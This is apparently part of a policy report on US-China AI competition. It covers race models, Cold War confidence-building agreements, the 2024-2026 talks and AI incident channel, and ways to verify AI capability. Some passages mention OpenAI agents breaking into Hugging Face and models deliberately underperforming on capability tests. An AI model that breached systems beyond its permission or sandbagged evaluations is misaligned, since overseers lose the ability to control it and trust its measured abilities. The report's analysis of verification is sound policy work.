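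Their other historical cases fit less well. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race if it had credibly revealed how few missiles it had. But accurate information did not stop the American buildup. The United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles when it discovered in 1961 that it had overestimated the Soviet force, and it had more than 1,000 by 1965. They also use South Africa to show that secrecy can prevent a race between close competitors, but in their account its main rivals were the two superpowers, which were far ahead of it.

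### Do these assumptions fit the United States and China?

In both models, the danger of openness depends on how much a state loses by coming second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a slightly better AI would let one country dominate another. The leader might need to be many generations ahead, and the follower could catch up by stealing the leader's weights or training on its outputs. If they are right, coming second is tolerable, which has the same effect in the models as low enmity. The United States and China would then have little reason to race harder if they learned that they were close. But their behavior depends on how much their political leaders believe they would lose by coming second.

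Decisiveness is also partly a matter of belief. Developers still disagree about which methods will lead to AGI, which suggests that luck plays a large part in the race, and this favors openness. If AI began to automate its own research, a small lead might grow more predictably, and two countries only months apart would have a stronger reason to cut corners. The case for sharing information about capability is therefore stronger now than it would be during such an acceleration. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk, because a state that believes the hype expects cutting corners to help it win.

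In both basic models, only the winner can cause a disaster. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone had won the race, and a Chinese laboratory in second place could have a similar accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk. In that version, both states took fewer precautions, because each received only part of the benefit of its own caution.

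The number of competitors may matter more than what they know about each other. Tan notes that private companies could turn a race between two countries into one with many players. In the table, increasing the number of teams from two to five under public knowledge raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent, a much larger change than switching from private to public knowledge. A Chinese disclosure could reassure the White House but do little to slow OpenAI, which also has to worry about Anthropic and Google.

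The models also assume that rivals see each other's strength all at once or never. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) more realistically assumes that a company's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, when it deploys them. With that delay, a government knows only how close the race was some months ago, and may still cut corners in case its rival has since pulled ahead.

Real people may also take more risks when they learn that they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were drawn to unsafe development when it offered them a chance to recover from a disadvantage. Their stated appetite for risk did little to predict their choices. The finding is weak evidence about governments because it comes from exploratory analysis of a simplified game, but it is a reason to doubt that a country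 will relax once it knows it is losing.

### Can ambiguity restrain a rival?

Outside these models, people usually complain that uncertainty makes governments plan for the worst. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that two sides can interpret the same uncertain situation differently, so that one side's reasonable hedge looks like aggression to the other. Uncertainty also encourages spying. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players in simulated AI races very often stole model weights or research secrets, and that the victims often discovered late in the game that they had lost their lead.

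Rehman's Modern War Institute essay contrasts this complaint with an argument by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher. Geist expects AI to make deception much more powerful. A country might use underwater drones that imitate the sound of its missile submarines, or insert false images into an enemy's satellite data. Rehman thinks the resulting uncertainty about the nuclear balance could lead to arms racing and more aggressive scouting. But it could also discourage a first strike, because an attacker would be less sure of finding every target.

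That doubt matters because an attacker's chance of failure grows with each submarine it has to destroy. Suppose it has to destroy ten to escape retaliation, and its chances against each are independent. If it has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, it has a 60 percent chance of destroying them all. If decoys lower the chance for each submarine to 80 percent, the chance of destroying all ten falls to 11 percent.

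The argument applies less well to AI projects, which are not weapons that can fire back. A government considering sabotaging a rival's project, as the MAIM proposal envisages, might hold back if it suspected that copies of the model were hidden elsewhere. This doubt about whether an attack would work restrains it much as doubt about submarines does. But uncertainty about how soon the rival will overtake it makes waiting seem more dangerous, which encourages an attack.

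Ambiguity can still reduce the pressure to respond. A government that only suspects a rival's breakthrough can avoid challenging it publicly, as Israel's nuclear opacity may have allowed other governments to do. Rehman also advises American officials to make fewer sweeping claims about AI wonder weapons, because such claims could worsen the nuclear competition with China and Russia. But he warns against ambiguity about a state's own ability to retaliate. If a government loses confidence that its nuclear weapons will be available when its leaders order their use, it may become more nervous in a crisis.

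### Would a visible threshold have caused a sprint?

A public test for AI would have removed some of this ambiguity, but Sputnik suggests that it might also have sped up the race. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, each superpower knew that the other had a satellite program, but President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority. After the launch, he gave the delayed American program, Vanguard, new urgency. A Vanguard rocket exploded in December, and the United States reached orbit with an Army rocket in January 1958. By the mid-1960s, it was spending more than 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA.

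Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as an example of public knowledge making a close race more dangerous. They cite the *Challenger* disaster as evidence, but that happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon. Two accidents in 1967 are better examples. Three American astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal, and a Soviet cosmonaut died in a spacecraft whose uncrewed test flights had gone badly. Both programs were under pressure to move quickly.

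Nuclear explosions had a similar effect. Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet bomb project within weeks of Hiroshima, and President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb about four months after announcing the first Soviet test. The competition in the race models ends when somebody wins, but in these cases the loser kept going, because a second atomic power could deter the first, and the country that lost the race to orbit could still be first to the Moon.

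Most countries did not respond to Soviet or American tests by building a bomb. Many could not have caught up, and some had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. If countries could see when a rival had crossed an AI threshold, those far behind might likewise decide not to race, but China is close enough to compete and has no stronger ally to rely on.

A clear demonstration would also show doubters that the technology can be built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause, and technological uncertainty is one of the variables that affect their choice. An unmistakable American success might convince China's doubters and start the race that Washington feared.

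DeepSeek's R1 model, whose release sent stocks down in January 2025, is a less certain parallel. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, but Microsoft and Meta had announced very large spending plans before the market fell, so it is hard to tell how much, if at all, R1 made American companies speed up.

Sputnik also had a benefit the Kremlin had not planned. American officials had worried that Moscow would object to satellites passing over Soviet territory, but Moscow was in a poor position to complain after Sputnik had passed over the United States. American satellites later took the photographs that corrected the mistaken belief in a missile gap. A visible breakthrough can thus start a race and also make it easier for rivals to watch each other.

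### What is worth telling a rival?

Information about capability has the most mixed effects. In the race models, sharing it is better when rivals are far apart or when luck matters a great deal, and withholding it is better when a close race is nearly certain to go to whoever is slightly ahead. A government could not easily choose case by case, because if it published its position only when the gap was large, its rival would take silence as a sign that the gap was small. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not let the states in their model decide what to reveal, and leave such choices for later work.

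Much of the pressure on Eisenhower after Sputnik came from the American public, so the case is a stronger reason to avoid dramatic demonstrations than to avoid quiet exchanges of evidence. Geist's argument is a reason to keep some details secret, such as where submarines are, but not to hide how far a country is from a major AI advance.

The case for sharing safety methods is stronger because it does not depend on the size of the gap. Suppose American and Chinese developers exchanged techniques that halved how much a given level of safety slows them down. In the first model, this is equivalent to doubling *µ*. For two teams with an enmity of 1, raising *µ* from 2 to 4 lowers the risk from 33 to 8 percent under private knowledge and from 42 to 23 percent under public knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* also describes a possible pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the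 laggard agrees not to pursue a particular risky technology.

Reliable information about intentions would reduce enmity. With a *µ* of 1, halving enmity lowers the risk under public knowledge from 67 to 42 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing might make sense if the other side were certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible. Rendall and colleagues add that talk of a race could provoke one even if China is not racing now. Evidence that a rival is not racing would therefore be more useful than another estimate of how many months behind it is. The rival's denials would not be good evidence, because it could deny racing whether or not it was.

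Safety information is easier to check because developers can try a method themselves, but it can also reveal capabilities. When OpenAI explained how its agents had reached Hugging Face, it gave Chinese developers a warning that could help them contain their own agents, but also told Beijing what American agents could do.

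## What have rival states agreed to tell each other about AI?

The United States and the Soviet Union also had to decide what was safe to tell a rival. From 1963 they made a series of agreements that revealed little about either side's strength. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures. They are exchanges of information, notifications or channels of contact meant to reduce misjudgment, usually without binding limits on arms.

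### What the Cold War agreements disclosed

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed about 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first long offer of a settlement. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. They used a teleprinter instead of a telephone, partly because officials thought written messages would cause fewer misunderstandings than speech. Later agreements specified what each side should report.

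| Agreement | What each side undertook to tell the other |
|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing in particular, but leaders could exchange written messages quickly |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, unidentified objects on missile warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war, and missile launches beyond its own territory toward the other side |
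| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Dangerous activities on the high seas, usually three to five days ahead |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Exercises of more than 25,000 troops, at least 21 days ahead |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Exercises of at least 13,000 troops, at least 42 days ahead, with foreign observers at the largest |
| Missile launch agreement, 1988 | Every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile, at least 24 hours ahead, with the launch and impact areas |

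The hotline delivered messages faster but gave leaders no new reason to trust them. Leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were heading there only to investigate. Without that message, Moscow might have thought the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved a fleet closer. In December 1979 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter over the hotline that Afghanistan's government had invited Soviet troops in, and Carter did not believe him.

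Less is known about how the 1971 agreement worked. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded training data into American warning computers, which then showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers soon recognized the error, but the press reported it and Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain of the danger. The Soviet Union had its own false alarm in 1983, which Stanislav Petrov dismissed, and kept it secret until the 1990s. The agreement left each government to judge whether its own false alarm had created a risk of war, though that government had the most reason to stay silent. Each could argue that there had been no risk because its own officers had caught the mistake.

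The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement has the best record. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships often harassed each other at sea and sometimes collided. The agreement barred captains from simulating attacks on the other side's ships and gave them signals for announcing their maneuvers, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. By the US Navy's count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. Relations had also improved in the early 1970s, so the agreement may not be the only cause of the decline, but it kept working after relations worsened again. It could not settle political disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right of passage through Soviet waters.

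Advance notices of exercises and launches revealed some military strength, but a rival would probably have seen 13,000 troops gathering, or a missile in flight, without them. With notice, the rival could understand what it was about to see, and an unannounced exercise became a warning sign. Governments could also check what they had been told. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, the first inspection under the Stockholm Document.

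The precedents fit AI least well on this point. If a company begins using a powerful new model internally, foreign governments may see nothing that needs explaining, and they would not notice if no notification came.

### Proposals for AI

Researchers have adapted many of these measures to AI. *AI and International Stability*, by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2021), focuses on armed forces. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, by Shoker and colleagues (2023), reports the results of a workshop that focused more on companies and their models, held by OpenAI and a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

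Few of the proposals would make a state reveal its AI capability. The workshop came closest, suggesting that states share system cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results, as well as evaluations and the data behind them. It also suggested collaborative red teaming, in which outsiders help attack a model to find its weaknesses. One objection is that a rival could use detailed results to decide what to copy or defend against, while a developer that chooses which results to share can leave out important ones. Governments could avoid helping rivals in this way by sharing tests and keeping the scores private. American and Chinese testers who used the same methods would at least understand each other's published figures. But the scores would then prove nothing to a rival unless the two sides also developed a way to measure together.

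Proposals about intentions are more common. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies the four kinds of costly signal to AI. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. CSET saw this as a sign that Anthropic was willing to give up early sales to avoid hastening a race. But a foreign government sees only that there is no product, and cannot tell whether the company is holding back or hiding something. The company can reduce that doubt by explaining its decision and letting an independent body test the model, as Anthropic did when AISI examined Mythos Preview.

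Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* addresses the larger question of how the United States could calm fears that it will use powerful AI to dominate other countries. Any such assurance runs into Fearon's commitment problem, because a country that gains overwhelming power can break its earlier promises. One answer is that even temporary restraint can be useful if rivals would see it end. For example, if foreign scientists worked inside an American laboratory, sending them home would alert their governments, though they might take the laboratory's secrets with them.

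Horowitz and Scharre also recommended that nuclear powers commit to strict human control over nuclear launch decisions. Outsiders cannot verify this commitment, because a command center looks the same whether a person or a program makes the decision. But a government that makes the promise probably means it, since it would not want a software error to start a nuclear war. For the same reason, the promise is little evidence of how the government would behave when restraint meant giving up an advantage.

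One proposal for improving safety is that armed forces explain how they test AI systems and work toward common standards. This could help a rival build more reliable weapons, but the usual reply is that an accident with those weapons could start a war between the two countries. American officials reasoned this way about nuclear weapons in December 1962, when John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, publicly described the electronic locks the United States was fitting to its bombs, partly in the hope that the Soviets would adopt something similar.

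Horowitz and Scharre proposed adapting the 1972 naval agreement on incidents at sea to cover autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles. The two sides would agree on how their machines should behave near each other's forces, and might mark them to show that no one was aboard. The Berkeley workshop also proposed setting up crisis hotlines and keeping shared records of AI failures.

A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. But in September 2024, China gave the United States advance notice, which the Pentagon welcomed, before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. These two cases suggest that Beijing is more willing to announce its own plans than to talk after a confrontation has begun. That reluctance to talk would be a serious weakness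 in a channel for AI accidents.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments on the American side. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, four other government bodies responsible for technology, industry or planning, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither country's defense ministry appears on the list.

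Both governments called the talks constructive, but the separate summaries compared in PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* had little in common. The Americans said they had raised China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese said they had complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They had some reason to be suspicious, since the United States was already restricting China's access to advanced chips.

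The United States and China found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. The United States pledged in 2022 to keep a human involved in any decision to use them. On the day of the Geneva talks, Scharre pointed out that China's military had not done the same and called this "a low bar to clear" (Keaten, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, 2024). Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement together before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

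The sentence covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries can still use AI to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation. Neither country offered a way to check that the other was complying. Even so, China publicly accepted a limit it had not accepted six months earlier.

### The incident channel of 2026

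Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found it uninterested. This changed in the spring of 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos Preview had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. If their account is right, a company's demonstration did more to restart the talks than Sullivan's advice. But Chinese officials have not publicly given Mythos Preview as their reason.

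In September, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva. That morning, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, saw this contrast as a sign that Trump's public position did not match his officials' diplomacy. Such a mismatch makes it harder for Chinese analysts to read U.S. intentions.

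A White House fact sheet lists two relevant commitments by the United States and China, which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The countries set up the Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what each side would have to report.

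In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. Such an exchange would cover testing methods rather than results, and it resembles what Horowitz and Scharre had proposed for armed forces.

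Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing had objected, so export controls were a source of tension at these talks, as they had been in Geneva. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

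It is unclear exactly what Trump and Xi agreed. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If an officer launches a swarm of drones that then chooses its own targets, that might satisfy the second version but not the first. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

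VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Chinese accounts were more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". China's foreign ministry did not mention any limits on military systems. Bessent may have described a real agreement that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have made a general remark by Xi sound more specific than it was. Either way, the United States would find it hard to accuse China of breaking a rule that China has never stated in public.

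Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" on 20 November did not clear this up. He was due to meet Xi again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government appears to have announced a further step on AI since Shenzhen, or confirmed that the Super Intelligence Dialogue held a separate session in November.

Neither country has agreed to disclose what its AI can do. A government could attend every session of the dialogue, describe its testing methods in full and report every accident without mentioning a test score, a training run or a model that one of its companies keeps for internal use. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA quotes, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thought talking could help both governments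 understand the risks.

### What a working channel still needs

Before they can use the channel, the two sides have to agree on which incidents count. Paul Triolo, the China specialist, suggested to VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Their suggestions give different answers for some plausible cases:

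| Event | Unauthorized access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| An American AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers | Report | Report |
| American AI agents break into an American company, as happened to Hugging Face | Report | Depends on the damage |
| An American AI agent breaks into an Australian government website | No report | Probably no report |
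| A laboratory finds that its model can now do most AI research by itself | No report | No report |

The last event would interest a rival most. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes unexpected behavior during AI research among the incidents that the channel might cover, but a developer that had set out to automate research would be unlikely to report success as an accident. She puts deliberate attacks in a separate category. Bessent has accused people of using Chinese models in cyberattacks. A government could use the channel to complain about such attacks, but one that had ordered an attack would have no reason to report it.

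The governments also need to learn of incidents themselves before they can tell each other about them. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that the White House reached with AI companies in September commits the companies to find and fix safety problems, but not to report those problems to regulators or to meet any deadline. A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing ways for companies to report incidents, but it can't require them to.

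Some US states have gone further. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and to tell the authorities within 24 hours about an imminent danger to life. These reports are useful to California, but they don't directly inform the federal officials who would have to call Beijing, and 15 days is too long in a crisis. Even a strict federal deadline would start only once the company knew what had happened, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

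China's government has more power over its companies but has divided AI oversight among many agencies. Lee and Hedlin write that China's internet regulator has recently demanded safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. Other agencies supervise industry, investment and science, and no central body specializes in AI safety. Many of the people with the most technical experience work at private institutes, which have no authority to demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, so Beijing may learn early what some of those models can do, but it will not necessarily learn when they misbehave.

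Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff on both sides, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions. The staff would have to judge quickly whether strange network traffic came from an AI agent, a criminal or a foreign army, and decide how much they could tell the other side without revealing how they knew. He thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. America's testing center, CAISI, could supply some of the staff, but Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI.

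Warnings also have to reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket that looked on Russian radar like a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had notified the Russian government weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who opened the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear strike. The officers then determined that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

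## Could rivals build a shared test of AI capability?

Through a warning channel, each government learns only what the other chooses to say. In a shared test, the two governments would measure something together, so neither would have to rely entirely on the other's word. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1988, when teams from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

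### A dispute over kilotons

President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, limiting underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Both governments said they were complying, but for most of the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, blame the accusations on a correction that American analysts had set too low. The analysts estimated yields from a formula:

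*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

Here *M* is the seismic magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants taken from earlier American and French tests. The hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, but the cooler rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than a Nevada explosion of the same yield. For example, in 1965 the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons. Air Force advisers agreed in 1977 that the formula needed a correction for Soviet tests, but they recommended one only about half the size the data suggested, because they did not want to underestimate any test. As a result, Soviet explosions near the limit appeared to exceed it.

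The estimates also had random errors. American officials described them as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, judged this kind of remote measurement too inaccurate to verify the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine replied that analysts could have made the estimates much more accurate by combining several types of seismic wave and calibrating the formula with Soviet explosions of known yield.

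### Measuring each other's explosions

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and they calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens and the properties of the rock. The Soviet government preferred seismic measurements. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the two governments settled the disagreement by allowing either method in a Joint Verification Experiment, with one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at each site.

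CORRTEX requires a very straight hole, because a one-meter error in the distance to the bomb can change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Soviets said they could not drill one accurately enough. The United States therefore flew seven large planeloads of drilling equipment to Kazakhstan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited*. Troy Wade, who ran the U.S. Energy Department's weapons program, recalled in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007) that he had expected Moscow to refuse the offer of equipment.

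The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988. Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX measured its yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been an American violation, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140. American officials insisted that the true yield was below the limit. The two results were compatible, since CORRTEX had a stated uncertainty of about 30 percent, but a single explosion could not show which method was better. After the Soviet explosion on 14 September, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988).

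Each side had to let the other's weapons scientists work at its test site. Each also handed over detailed data on five of its large explosions since 1978, the first such data Moscow had provided. Neither side wanted to reveal its bomb designs, and Wade explained that instruments so close to a bomb could record more than its yield, so the teams agreed on devices and procedures to limit what the instruments could pick up. Under a companion treaty of 1976, visitors would bring two complete sets of equipment, and the host could take the equipment apart and choose which set they used, but the two countries never applied this safeguard.

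The Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force in December 1990 with a verification protocol that let each side make on-site measurements of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine still consider much of the dispute over measurement artificial. In their view, the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed a complete test ban and used the dispute to delay one. A government that opposed limits on AI could do the same, because it could easily find real flaws in any test of AI capability.

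### What an AI test would need

The 1988 teams had two advantages that AI testers would lack. Both sides agreed to measure energy in kilotons, and seismic stations around the world could detect any explosion near 150 kilotons, including tests the other side hadn't been invited to observe. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. American inspectors, for example, used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but AI has no comparable measurement.

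Governments would first have to agree on what to measure. They are unlikely to agree on a score for AGI, but they might agree on something narrower, such as how often a system takes over a particular simulated network using a fixed number of tokens. They could calibrate their methods by separately running the same open-weight model and comparing scores. Any difference would have to come from their methods or from chance. Similarly, under the 1990 protocol, if one side planned a test with an unusual layout, the other could demand a standard explosion for comparison.

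The tester also has to know which system it is testing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest comparing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the tested model has the same hash as the one in daily use, the owner has not swapped in a weaker model for the test, but the owner could still have a stronger one.

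To elicit a model's capabilities adequately, a tester needs time, good tools and often permission to retrain the model, so the owner has to grant deep access. The owner also wants to keep the weights secret, and the tester wants to keep the tasks secret so that the owner can't train the model on them before the test.

Finally, the test has to withstand cheating, and the likely kind depends on what the test is for. A government that wants to deter a rival will try to raise its score, perhaps by having people secretly help the model, while one that wants to show it is far from a dangerous threshold will try to lower its score. Low scores are harder to check, because a model may perform below its ability, whether or not its owner trained it to. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a test has revealed everything a sufficiently advanced system can do.

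### Four candidates

No existing approach meets all five requirements:

| Approach | Agreed quantity | Strongest system | Elicitation | Secrets | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint exercises by AI safety institutes | Yes, for the chosen tasks | No, only released or supplied models | Good for open weights, limited for closed models | Little at risk with open weights | Repeat tests may catch an owner, but perhaps not a model |
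| Evaluators inside laboratories | Possible | Likely, if they can see every internal model | Good, if they can use the company's own tools | At risk, because people can leak | They can compare test results with daily use |
| Sealed tests on secure hardware | Yes, because both sides approve the test | No, only proof of which model ran | Limited to methods both sides approve | Good in principle, doubtful against a state | Little protection |
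| Verifying computing use | Yes, but not a measure of capability | Can limit the size of a hidden training run | Not needed | Depends on how much inspectors see | Owners can misreport what chips did |

An international network of AI safety institutes has run joint exercises since November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. In 2025 members tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The exercises were mainly meant to test methods, and they showed that institutes from different countries can agree on tasks and scoring. China was not a founding member. The American and British institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 in 2026 came closer to a test of a rival's model, but two allies carried it out. If a Chinese institute ran the same tests on K3, both sides could find out whether their methods agree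 without either handing over a secret model.

Evaluators inside a laboratory could see much more. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could test new checkpoints before release and learn how staff use them. But Beijing would have little reason to trust an American evaluator's report on an American company, especially if the company could edit it. Beijing would find a Chinese evaluator more convincing, but American officials would worry about theft. Both governments might accept experts from a third country, although those experts would also see secrets worth stealing.

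A sealed test would require less trust in people. It would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that prevents even the computer's owner from reading or changing its contents. The model's owner would load the encrypted weights, the tester would load the encrypted tasks, and the chip would run only code that both had approved. It would then release the agreed result with a signed hash of the model.

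In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this nearly solved in theory for simple tests, but they thought proof that the same model had run in training, testing and deployment was still one to four years from practical use. The protected mode on Nvidia's AI chips then worked on only one chip at a time, too few for a frontier model. Nvidia has since extended it to groups of chips, but security remains a serious problem. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. They showed that it could also undermine Nvidia's protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a government testing a model in its own data center would have.

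### Counting computing instead

Inspectors could instead check how much computing a country has used, a method called compute accounting. A data center declares what its chips have done, and inspectors rerun samples of the work to check the declaration. They then add up the verified chip-hours and calculate whether the remaining hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

A data center with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 95 percent of them, 3.6 million remain unverified. If each chip does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, those hours allow about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. This is well below what the largest training runs need, but Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Even a thorough inspection could therefore miss enough computing to train another R1.

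Honest records can also be hard to interpret. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10<sup>25</sup> calculations might use 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A cheating developer could pass off secret training as such repetition.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 mechanisms for checking AI development, in six layers. Each layer includes a mechanism for every part of verification, so inspectors would not have to rely on a single technology. Many of the mechanisms still need research, but Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower protections and interviews with AI staff as highly feasible within a year because these need no new technology.

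### Proving that nothing stronger exists

A successful test can prove that a state has a capability, but not that it lacks a stronger one. If a Chinese model fails to take over a simulated network, China may still have a better model elsewhere, or may build one next month by retraining the same weights.

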